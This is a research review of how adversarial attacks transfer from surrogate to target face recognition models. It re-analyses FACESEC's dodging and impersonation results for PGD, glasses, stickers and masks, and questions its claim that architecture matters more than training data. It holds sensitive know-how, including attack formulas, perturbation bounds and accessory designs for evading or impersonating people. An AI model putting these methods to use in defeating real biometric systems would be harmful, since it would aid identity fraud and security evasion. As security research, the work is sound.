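# How surrogate model similarity affects the transfer of adversarial attacks on face recognition

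## How an attack built on one face recognition model reaches another

Adversarial attacks on face recognition are deliberate changes to a face image, or to what a person wears in front of a camera, that cause a recognition system to misidentify the person. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the system's neural network, calculates how each pixel affects the output, and changes the pixels accordingly. Operators of real systems rarely share copies, so the attacker can instead craft the image on a different face recognition network, the surrogate model, and present it to the real system, the target model. If the image also fools the target, the attack has transferred. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strict form of this attack, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while crafting the image, so the target's answers cannot guide the changes.

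An attack's success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Researchers have mostly studied resemblance in architecture (the design of the network's layers and connections, without its learned weights) and in training set (the face images and identities from which the network learned). Experiments have given conflicting results about which matters more. Findings for faint changes spread over a whole image also may not hold for glasses, stickers and masks.

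### From a photograph to a decision

Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the usual pipeline. Software finds the face in the picture and aligns it using landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. A deep neural network, the target of transfer attacks, then turns the aligned face into an embedding, typically a vector of a few hundred numbers. Finally, the system compares that vector with the one from a stored photograph.

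Zhong and Deng (2020) explain in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* that the network first learns to classify, with a final layer that assigns a probability to each identity in the training set. At test time the system drops this layer and keeps the vector that feeds into it, called the embedding, which it scales to length one. It takes a short distance between two embeddings as evidence that two photographs show the same person. Some studies measure Euclidean distance and others cosine similarity, but for vectors of length one the two rank pairs identically, since $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$.

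Two photographs count as a match if the distance the model computes between them is below a chosen threshold. Zhong and Deng computed distances for 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public test collection, and set each model's threshold to give a false acceptance rate of 0.001, meaning that the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. Half the pairs in LFW's standard list show different people, so about three wrongly accepted pairs determine the threshold. A stricter threshold makes it harder to impersonate someone else and easier to avoid being recognized, so attack success rates measured at different thresholds are not directly comparable.

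Systems that compare embeddings in this way are open-set, meaning they can be used on people who were not in their training data. A closed-set system keeps the final layer and picks one identity from a fixed list of people in its training set. Either kind could control an office door that admits a hundred known employees, but a border gate needs an open-set system because it has to handle people who were not in the training set.

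### Two goals, four formulas

In a dodging attack, the attacker wants the system to fail to recognise him or her. Impersonation demands more, since the system must take the attacker for one chosen other person. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition under different kinds of attack, write each goal as an optimisation problem:

| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
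|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | $\max_{\delta}\ \ell(S(x+M\delta),\,y)$ | $\min_{\delta}\ \ell(S(x+M\delta),\,y_t)$ |
| Open-set | $\max_{\delta}\ d(S(x+M\delta),\,S(x^*))$ | $\min_{\delta}\ d(S(x+M\delta),\,S(x_t^*))$ |

Here $x$ is the attacker's photograph, $\delta$ the change to it, and $S$ the face recognition model. In the closed-set row, $\ell$ is the classification loss, which grows as the model gives the named identity a lower probability; $y$ is the attacker's identity and $y_t$ the identity to imitate. In the open-set row, $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, $x^*$ is another photograph of the attacker and $x_t^*$ a photograph of the person to imitate. The mask $M$ is a matrix the size of the image, with ones where pixels may change and zeros elsewhere. All four problems require $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.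 In a transfer attack, the attacker solves the problem with a surrogate in place of $S$, then tries the result on the target.

Zhong and Deng found that impersonation attacks based on embedding distance transferred better than those using the surrogate's training labels in all twelve pairings of surrogate and target. The attacker's goal also affects transfer. In tests on ordinary object photographs, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that images made to provoke any wrong answer transferred easily, while images made on one surrogate to provoke a specific wrong answer almost never produced that answer in the target model.

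### Projected gradient descent on a surrogate

The standard way to solve these problems for faint, image-wide changes is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark. For dodging, each round applies

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

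where $L$ is the loss or distance that the attacker wants to raise. The process starts from the photograph plus a little random noise. The attacker runs the image through the surrogate and computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for every pixel value, how much a slight increase would raise $L$. Only the sign of each entry counts: every pixel value goes up or down by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back to the limit any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. For impersonation the step runs the other way, to shrink the loss or distance.

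Tong and colleagues ran 40 such rounds with the usual bound of 8/255. This lets each colour value change by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files, or about 3% of the range. In this digital attack $M$ contains only ones, so the change covers the whole image.

Repeating the attack step can hurt transfer because every step is chosen to raise the surrogate's own loss. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared repeated steps with the one-step method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). On the surrogate, an object classifier called Inception v3, repetition raised the success rate from 72.3% to 100%, but on a second network, Inception v4, it lowered the rate from 28.2% to 22.8%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the image becomes tailored to a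 weakness specific to the surrogate. Face embeddings follow this pattern less closely. In Zhong and Deng's tests, repeated steps transferred better than one step in ten of twelve pairings.

One remedy is momentum, in which the attacker keeps a running total of gradients, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x L / \lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$, and steps along the sign of $g_{t+1}$ rather than of the latest gradient alone. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and at zero the method reduces to the plain iterative attack. Directions that recur across iterations accumulate while erratic ones cancel, so the search is less likely to stop at a poor local maximum. In the same Inception test, momentum raised transfer from 22.8% to 48.8% and left success on the surrogate at 100%.

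Liu and colleagues introduced the other common remedy, the ensemble surrogate. The attacker optimises one image against several models at once, because a change that fools all of them probably exploits something they have in common. Dong and colleagues take a weighted average of the models' logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, which works for classifiers with the same list of identities. Embeddings from separate models have no common coordinates, so Zhong and Deng compute the distance inside each model and combine the gradients. Against one closed-set target in FACESEC, replacing the best single surrogate with an ensemble of four raised PGD's transfer rate from 0.42 to 0.73 but barely changed the rate for stickers. An experiment that uses an ensemble in one condition and a single surrogate in another therefore changes the number of surrogates along with the factor being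 tested.

### Glasses, stickers and masks

The same formulas describe accessory attacks, but the main limit on the change is now $M$ rather than $\epsilon$. For a sticker, Tong and colleagues set $M$ to one on the cheeks and forehead, about 20% of the image, and to zero elsewhere. They raised $\epsilon$ to 255/255, which lets a pixel inside the region take any colour, and ran 200 rounds. The glasses attack confines the change to the outline of a frame.

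Cloth cannot reproduce pixel-sized detail, so the mask attack optimises a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours, which a fixed transformation stretches and bends to fit the lower face. This gives the attack only 384 colour values to choose. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the digital attack slightly adjusts about 150,000 colour values, and the sticker attack sets about 30,000 of them freely.

These accessories exist only in image files, and Tong and colleagues call them physically realizable attacks. In a physical attack, someone makes the object, wears it and faces a camera. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) is a physical study, with ten subjects under indoor and outdoor light. Tong and colleagues argue that resistance to simulated accessories sets a lower bound on resistance to real ones, because a simulation has fewer constraints to satisfy. This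 holds for the best possible accessory of each kind, but a search on a surrogate may not find the best one, so a simulated success rate is only a rough guide to the rate on camera.

### What surrogate and target can share

Tong and colleagues write the target as $S = f(h; D)$, where $f$ is the training procedure, $h$ is the architecture and $D$ is the training set. The attacker may have to substitute another architecture $h'$, another training set $D'$, or both, which gives four cases, including the one where no substitution is needed.

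| | Different training set | Same training set |
|---|---|---|
| **Different architecture** | Neither shared: $f(h'; D')$ | Training set shared: $f(h'; D)$ |
| **Same architecture** | Architecture shared: $f(h; D')$ | Both shared: $f(h; D)$ |

The table simplifies both axes. A different training set can contain new photographs of the same people or photographs of an entirely different population, and two architectures may differ only in depth or belong to unrelated families.

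The case where both are shared has a more serious ambiguity, because the attacker could be using either a retrained copy of the target or the target itself. Training starts from random weights, so an attacker who repeats the target's recipe exactly still gets a network with different weights. An attack built on this retrained twin is a transfer attack, whereas one computed on the target's exact weights is a white-box attack and involves no transfer. FACESEC's "full knowledge" case is a white-box attack. Tong and colleagues reason that the attacker could reproduce the system offline, but they compute the attack on the target itself.

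Mądry and colleagues measured both on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of objects, using a network hardened by training on attacked images. It classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. Seven rounds of PGD on its exact weights cut that to 50.0%, while the same attack built on an independently trained twin cut it only to 64.2%. The attack built on the twin thus did about three fifths as much damage. With a different loss function and 30 rounds, it did about one fifth as much. The gap might differ for an unhardened network, but white-box results clearly cannot replace results from a twin.

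A surrogate can also start from the same checkpoint (saved set of learned weights) as the target and then continue training on other data. Such a surrogate shares its starting weights with the target as well as its architecture, even if an experimenter classifies it only as a same-architecture surrogate.

### The first test of the two factors

The two-factor question dates from the earliest work on adversarial images in deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first crafted adversarial images on each of six small classifiers of handwritten digits and tested them on the other five. The share misclassified ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. All six classifiers were trained on the same data, so the experiment could not show how the training set affects transfer.

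For a second test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two networks with different layer widths on the first half, and a third, with the same widths as one of those two, on the second half. For each network, they crafted the smallest change to every test image that would fool it, tried the changed images on the other two networks, and then repeated the trial with the changes amplified. Each row below gives the results for one pair of networks in both directions.

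| What the two networks shared | Error, smallest changes | Error, amplified changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training half | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| Layer widths | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Neither | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of similar size, for comparison | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

When the changes to the images were amplified, sharing only the training half gave an average error of 97%. Sharing only the layer widths gave 35%, no better than the 36% for sharing neither. Nearly all the difference in error on these digits came from the training data, the opposite of what Tong and colleagues later reported for faces. But the two architectures were the same simple type of network with different numbers of units, and each network was trained only once. The test also didn't include a second network trained on the same half with the same layer widths.

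Liu and colleagues later compared far larger networks, all trained on ImageNet. Images crafted on VGG-16, an unrelated design, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%, while images crafted on ResNet-50's close relatives ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 reduced it to 18% and 21%. With only 100 test images, those figures are practically equal, though another unrelated design, GoogLeNet, was a clearly worse surrogate at 34%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a much larger comparison of 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors, reports more transfer between detectors that share a network design and between those that share data. The exact design mattered most under one attack algorithm, and the data mattered most under another.

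## Shared architecture against shared training data: the FACESEC test on closed-set systems

Szegedy and colleagues compared the two factors on handwritten digits and found that shared training data accounted for nearly all the difference in transfer. In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues concluded the opposite for faces, that an attacker gains far more from knowing the target's architecture than from knowing its training set. Surrogates with the target's architecture did produce higher success rates, often by a wide margin. But those surrogates apparently also began training from the same saved weights as the target, so architecture alone may not explain the margin.

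### Five public models and one hundred people

Tong and colleagues selected 181 photographs of each of 100 people from VGGFace2, a public collection of face photographs. For each person, they used 150 photographs for training, 30 for validation and one for the attack. Every target was a closed-set classifier, which assigned each photograph to one of the 100 people.

Tong and colleagues did not train these classifiers from scratch. They started from five publicly available face recognition models:

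| Target | Architecture | Data behind the public model | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | VGGFace | VGGFace | Triplet |
| FaceNet | InceptionResNet | CASIA-WebFace | Triplet |
| ArcFace18 | IResNet18 | MS-Celeb-1M | ArcFace |
| ArcFace50 | IResNet50 | MS-Celeb-1M | ArcFace |
| ArcFace101 | IResNet101 | MS-Celeb-1M | ArcFace |

VGGFace is the name of a model, an architecture and a data set, and the data set is different from VGGFace2. The three ArcFace models share a basic design but differ in depth. FACESEC added a final layer with 100 outputs, one per person, to each public model. It then trained the resulting model for 60 passes through the 15,000 training photographs, or about 14,000 updates of 64 photographs each.

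When FaceNet was the target, Tong and colleagues tested a shared training set alone by training the other four architectures on FaceNet's 15,000 photographs and attacking all four at once. To test a shared architecture alone, they attacked a single InceptionResNet trained on other VGGFace2 photographs of the same 100 people. To test the case where neither was shared, they attacked an ensemble of the other four architectures trained on those other photographs. In the "full knowledge" condition, they computed the attack on FaceNet itself. All the transfer attacks used momentum.

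They repeated this for each target with the four attacks described earlier: PGD, glasses, stickers and masks. For impersonation, they assigned each person the next person on the list, and an attack succeeded only if the target gave that person's name. A target that guessed at random would give the assigned name about once in 100 attempts.

The success rate for dodging is one minus the target's accuracy, so a photograph that the target would have misidentified without the attack also counts as a success. Such photographs must be rare, because several sticker attacks had success rates of 0.00 or 0.01.

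### Dodging: a large gain from architecture, a small one from data

| Attack | Target | Neither shared | Training set shared | Architecture shared | Lead of architecture over training set (arithmetic) | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | VGGFace | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| | FaceNet | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace18 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.99 |
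| | ArcFace101 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.76* | *0.79* | *0.91* | *0.13* | *0.98* |
| Glasses | VGGFace | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| | FaceNet | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace18 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| | ArcFace101 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.11* | *0.13* | *0.55* | *0.42* | *0.99* |
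| Stickers | VGGFace | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| | FaceNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| | ArcFace101 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.02* | *0.03* | *0.40* | *0.37* | *0.97* |
| Masks | VGGFace | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| | FaceNet | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
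| | ArcFace18 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| | ArcFace101 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.28* | *0.36* | *0.68* | *0.32* | *1.00* |

On average, sharing the training photographs raised the attack success rate by 0.03 for PGD, 0.02 for glasses, almost nothing for stickers and 0.08 for masks. Sharing the architecture raised it by 0.16 for PGD and by between 0.37 and 0.44 for the three accessories. The same-architecture surrogate beat the same-data ensemble in 19 of the 20 rows.

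Shared data helped more than shared architecture only for PGD on ArcFace50, where the success rate was 0.90 with shared data and 0.81 with shared architecture. On ArcFace101, sharing the data appears to have slightly lowered PGD's success rate, from 0.81 to 0.78. PGD had less room to improve than the accessory attacks because it already succeeded three times in four with neither factor shared.

The results behind these averages varied widely by target. Stickers made on a same-architecture surrogate fooled FaceNet in 92 of 100 attempts but ArcFace101 in 8, and without FaceNet the sticker average falls from 0.40 to 0.27. Among the ArcFace models, stickers and masks transferred less as network depth increased.

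In the slides for their conference talk, Tong and colleagues support the claim about architecture with only the mask results. These are among the most consistent results, with shared architecture ahead of shared training data by 0.18 to 0.41 on every target. They are also the hardest to attribute to transfer, because the mask hides the lower face and takes up roughly a quarter of the image, and a plain mask might cause some misidentifications without any adversarial pattern. FACESEC has no plain mask for comparison, so some of the 0.28 success rate with neither architecture nor training data shared may come from the covering itself. That effect would raise all the mask success rates, but it would not explain why sharing the architecture more than doubles the rate.

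### Impersonation: accessories transfer to one target only

| Attack | Target | Neither shared | Training set shared | Architecture shared | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | VGGFace | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| | FaceNet | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| | ArcFace101 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
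| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.16* | *0.22* | *0.58* | *0.97* |
| Glasses | VGGFace | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| | FaceNet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| | ArcFace18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| | ArcFace101 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.01* | *0.01* | *0.08* | *0.82* |
| Stickers | VGGFace | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
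| | FaceNet | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| | ArcFace18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| | ArcFace101 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.00* | *0.00* | *0.04* | *0.80* |
| Masks | VGGFace | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| | FaceNet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| | ArcFace18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| | ArcFace50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
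| | ArcFace101 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| | *Average (arithmetic)* | *0.01* | *0.01* | *0.07* | *0.82* |

For PGD, the evidence that architecture matters more than training data is stronger in impersonation than in dodging. Shared data added 0.06 to the success rate on average and shared architecture added 0.42. ArcFace50, an exception in dodging, now fits the pattern, at 0.15 for data and 0.45 for architecture. The dodging rates were close to their ceiling, which left less room for a difference to appear.

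Accessory impersonation attacks succeeded in 0 to 2 of 100 attempts when the surrogate and target shared only training data or neither factor, which is about what random errors would produce. Sharing the architecture helped substantially only on FaceNet, one of the five targets, where success rates were 0.21 to 0.28. On the other four, no accessory exceeded 0.05.

The accessories' white-box success rates averaged about 0.8 but varied widely. Stickers computed on ArcFace101 itself succeeded half the time, so some of the failures on that target may reflect the difficulty of the task as well as a poor surrogate. On VGGFace, though, stickers never transferred, even though they always worked in the white-box condition.

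### One surrogate or four

In FACESEC, an attacker who knows the architecture gets one surrogate, while an attacker who does not gets an ensemble of four. This difference favours shared training data in the comparison with shared architecture.

A separate test of ensembles and momentum by Tong and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. For each target, they trained the other four architectures on the target's own photographs, attacked each surrogate separately and reported the rate for the one that worked best. The first four columns of rates below come from surrogates that share the target's training set. The last column repeats the rate for a single surrogate with the target's architecture, trained on other photographs. All are dodging rates averaged over the five targets (arithmetic).

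| Attack | Best single surrogate, no momentum | Best single surrogate, momentum | Ensemble, no momentum | Ensemble, momentum | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Glasses | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Stickers | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Masks | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

With one surrogate instead of four, PGD's average under shared data falls from 0.79 to 0.43, and shared architecture's lead widens from 0.13 to 0.49. On ArcFace50, the only case in the dodging results where shared data had done better, its rate drops from 0.90 to 0.55, well below the 0.81 for shared architecture. The ensemble evidently caused that exception. Even these figures are too favorable to shared data, because an attacker without access to the target could not tell which of the four surrogates would work best.

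The correction also changes the comparison between digital attacks and accessories. With ensembles, architecture seemed to matter far more for accessories than for PGD. With one surrogate on each side, shared architecture leads shared training data by 0.49 for PGD, 0.46 for glasses, 0.39 for stickers and 0.35 for masks. Much of the apparent difference arose because ensembles help digital attacks but do little for accessories. Accessories still depend more on architecture in relative terms. Glasses rise from 0.08 to 0.55, nearly sevenfold, while PGD roughly doubles.

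Tong and colleagues conclude that ensembles contribute more than momentum in most cases. This holds clearly for PGD, where the ensemble alone raised the average by 0.40 and momentum alone raised it by 0.11. The reverse holds for masks, where momentum alone added 0.10 and the ensemble alone added 0.07. Neither made any real difference for stickers, and they leave transferable glasses and stickers as an open problem.

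The "architecture unknown" label is also inexact for the three ArcFace models. When one of them is the target, the ensemble of the other four models includes its two siblings, which have the same basic design at a different depth and started from models trained on the same data with the same objective. An attacker who knew nothing about the target would have no reason to include them. If the siblings helped the attack, they raised the rates in the first two columns for these three targets and made architecture look less important than it is.

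### The shared checkpoint

The most serious problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that a target and its same-architecture surrogate may have started from the same weights. Tong and colleagues state that they "initialized each closed-set model with the corresponding open-set model", meaning the public model of the same architecture. They describe no other way of making a closed-set model, so this appears to apply to surrogates as well as targets. If so, a FaceNet target and its FaceNet surrogate both began with weights learned on CASIA-WebFace, then diverged over some 14,000 updates on different photographs.

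The surrogate therefore shared the target's architecture, its starting weights, and the data and objective used to learn those weights. The "training set shared" condition covered only the 15,000 photographs used in the last stage of training. The public VGGFace model had already learned to tell 2,622 people apart, according to *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019), before Tong and colleagues trained it on their 100 people. Most of what the targets had learned about faces probably came from that earlier training, which in this experiment was shared whenever the architecture was.

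The ArcFace siblings help narrow down which similarities matter for transfer. In the test with single surrogates, a sibling shared the ArcFace target's basic design, earlier training data, objective and final 15,000 photographs, but differed in exact depth and starting weights. The published rate is for the best of four surrogates, so no sibling can have exceeded it. For glasses, that rate was 0.03 on ArcFace18, 0.05 on ArcFace50 and 0.03 on ArcFace101. Surrogates with the target's exact architecture and starting weights, but different final photographs, reached 0.44, 0.44 and 0.26.

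For PGD, the ceilings were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.39, compared with 0.97, 0.81 and 0.86. Shared training data, early or late, therefore cannot explain the advantage on these three targets. The advantage must come from either the exact architecture or the exact starting weights, and FACESEC cannot separate the two. Separating them would require a surrogate with the target's architecture that started from an independently trained checkpoint.

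Work on other kinds of images suggests that starting weights can have a large effect on transfer. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public checkpoints and tested about 20,000 surrogate-target pairs that shared a checkpoint. Transferred attacks came close to white-box success when the target's training had changed only its newly added final layers, but transfer was much weaker when training had changed all the weights.

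Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the public checkpoint directly, using PGD to push an image's embedding as far as possible from the original, without training a surrogate for the target's task. On average this worked at least as well as attacking a surrogate trained exactly like the target except for batch size. They conclude that knowing the checkpoint is as useful as knowing everything else about the target's training. Their test shows that an attacker can get strong transfer from the checkpoint alone, but it does not quite support that conclusion, because the surrogate had also started from the same checkpoint.

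Tong and colleagues do not specify whether their final training changed every weight or only the added layer. Had they trained only the added layer, surrogate and target would compute identical embeddings, and nearly every attack that worked on one should have worked on the other. FaceNet comes close to this, with dodging rates of 83% to 100% under shared architecture. On ArcFace101, however, stickers succeeded 95% of the time when made on the target itself and 8% when made on the surrogate. The weights therefore probably moved far from their shared starting values, at least in the deeper ArcFace models.

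Two earlier studies had similar results to those of Arakelyan and colleagues. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that attacks transferred better between networks that started from a common model than between networks trained independently. In medical imaging, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) found much more transfer between pretrained networks than between networks that started from random weights, a difference of 20 to 50% in AUC, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy. Pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures, which cannot have the same starting weights, so shared starting weights were probably only part of the cause.

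The comparison of deepfake detectors that found different leading factors under different attacks comes closest to pulling these causes apart. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* covers 60 detectors that combine six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ordinary photographs or face recognition) and five final training sets. For each factor, the study compares pairs of detectors that share it with pairs that do not, while holding the other factors fixed. Sharing a factor raised the success rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

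| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Final training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

AutoAttack combines several algorithms, including a variant of PGD. CW-EOT searches for a change that still works after slight rotations, shifts and added noise. FACESEC merges the first two rows of this table into one condition, at least for surrogates with the target's exact architecture. If the two could be separated, architecture would still have the greater effect under AutoAttack, which is closer than CW-EOT to FACESEC's PGD. Under CW-EOT it would not, and even the final training data had more effect than architecture.

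These pretraining figures mostly reflect the detectors' shared pretraining data, and only to a small degree shared weights. The study's design yields 870 matched comparisons for pretraining, of which 750 involve two different architectures (calculated from the design). Its architecture figures average over pairs with and without the same starting weights, so this study, too, does not measure the exact contribution of a shared checkpoint. Detecting deepfakes is also a different task from recognising people.

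For some attackers, it hardly matters that the effects of shared architecture and shared training data are mixed together. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* describes an operator who retrains the last layers of the public VGGFace model to recognise five new faces. An attacker who guesses the public model gets both the architecture and the starting weights, and FACESEC's third column represents that threat reasonably well. It probably overstates the danger to an operator who trained a published architecture from random weights on private photographs.

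### An outsider who knows all one hundred people

When Tong and colleagues withheld the training set, they gave the attacker other VGGFace2 photographs of the same 100 people. Even the "zero knowledge" attacker therefore had the complete list of names and plenty of pictures of each person. This makes the two conditions with unknown data too favourable to the attacker and reduces the measured benefit of knowing the data. The small gains of 0.00 to 0.08 in dodging reflect the benefit of having the exact training photographs when the attacker already knows the people in them.

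The choice follows from the closed-set formulas, because an attacker who imitates a chosen person through the classification loss needs a surrogate with an output for that person. With a surrogate trained on other people, the attacker would have to use distances between embeddings instead. That attack would not necessarily be weaker, since Zhong and Deng found that embedding distances worked better than training labels for impersonation, but Tong and colleagues did not try it on closed-set targets. It is therefore unknown how much the success rate would fall if the attacker had no photographs of most people on the list.

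### The gap below the white-box rates

The last column seems at first to give training data a much larger role. When the attacker already knows the architecture, adding the training set appears to raise dodging success from 0.55 to 0.99 for glasses and from 0.40 to 0.97 for stickers. The increase for stickers is larger than the 0.37 gained from architecture.

But the final column holds white-box rates, and Tong and colleagues did not test attacks built on a separately trained copy of the target. Such attacks were much weaker than white-box attacks in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, so treating FACESEC's last step as the effect of sharing training data could greatly exaggerate that effect.

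Without a separate surrogate that shares both the target's architecture and its training data, it also remains unclear whether the two factors reinforce each other. Shared training photographs might help little when the architectures differ but a good deal when they match. The available figures cannot rule this out for accessories, where the white-box success rate exceeds the shared-architecture rate by between a third and three fifths of all attempts. They nearly rule it out for PGD in dodging attacks, where the gap is only 0.06.

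### What one hundred photographs can resolve

With 100 photographs, the 95% margin is about ±0.10 for a rate near 0.5 and ±0.06 for a rate near 0.9. The difference between two such rates is less certain than either rate. On ArcFace50, shared data leads by 0.09 under PGD, slightly less than the margin of 0.10, even before the correction for ensembles. Shared architecture's smaller leads under PGD on ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are also within their margins. Of the fifteen accessory comparisons, only stickers on ArcFace101, at 0.04 against 0.08, show a difference within the margin. These margins treat the two rates as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty because both attacks used the same photographs.

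Randomness in the attack itself seems to have little effect on the success rates. In a separate experiment on changes that work for many faces at once, Tong and colleagues included a setting with one face per change, which amounts to repeating the white-box attacks. Sixteen of the twenty rates were identical, and the largest difference was 0.03. But the repeats used the same trained models, and rates close to 1.00 have little room to vary. The repeats also don't show how much the middle columns would change if the surrogates were retrained. Tong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the variation could be considerable for surrogates that start from one checkpoint and diverge.

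### Later uses of the design

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) later compared a new attack with several older ones, including stickers and grid-patterned masks. In its black-box tests, the stickers and masks never exceeded a success rate of 17%. This fits FACESEC's finding that stickers transfer weakly when the architecture is unknown, but FACESEC's masks did better than that in dodging attacks. The 2023 study does not compare shared architecture with shared data.

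*ReFace* (2022) comes closer to the missing comparison. It varies architecture, training objective and random starting weights across face recognition networks of 22 to 118 layers. Two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights would show what architecture contributes without a shared checkpoint. However, all the networks were trained on VGGFace2, so the design can test the first half of FACESEC's claim but can't compare the effect of architecture with that of training data.

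## The same comparison in face verification: FACESEC and Ulixes

In FACESEC's closed-set test, surrogates that shared the target's architecture apparently also started from its saved weights, so it was unclear how much the shared architecture helped on its own. Face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can attack public models as released, without retraining them from a common starting point. Tong and colleagues attacked six verification models in an appendix to FACESEC. In *Ulixes*, Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested five, using software that alters people's photographs to protect them from face recognition.

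In both studies, images crafted on one FaceNet model worked very well against another FaceNet model trained on different photographs. Shared training data seems to have helped much less. However, both studies' evidence about shared architecture depends on FaceNet, and the Ulixes results are hard to rely on because they contain an unexplained pattern.

### FACESEC's six verification models

Tong and colleagues used their five public models directly as targets and added a sixth, FaceNet+, by training FaceNet on VGGFace2. The original FaceNet was trained on CASIA-WebFace, so the two share an architecture but not a training set. The three ArcFace models allow the opposite comparison because they differ in depth but were all trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

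For dodging, Tong and colleagues altered 100 frontal photographs from LFW, each of a different person. The target compared each altered photograph with another photograph of the same person. The attack succeeded if the similarity fell below a threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.001. The researchers crafted each image on a single surrogate, so this test avoids the closed-set test's imbalance between one surrogate and an ensemble of four.

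A separate test attacked two targets, VGGFace and FaceNet, each using an ensemble of the other four public models as the surrogate. None of those four shared the target's architecture or training set, so the test provides a baseline for surrogates that share neither.

| Surrogate | Target | What they shared | PGD dodging rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet+ | FaceNet | Architecture | 94% |
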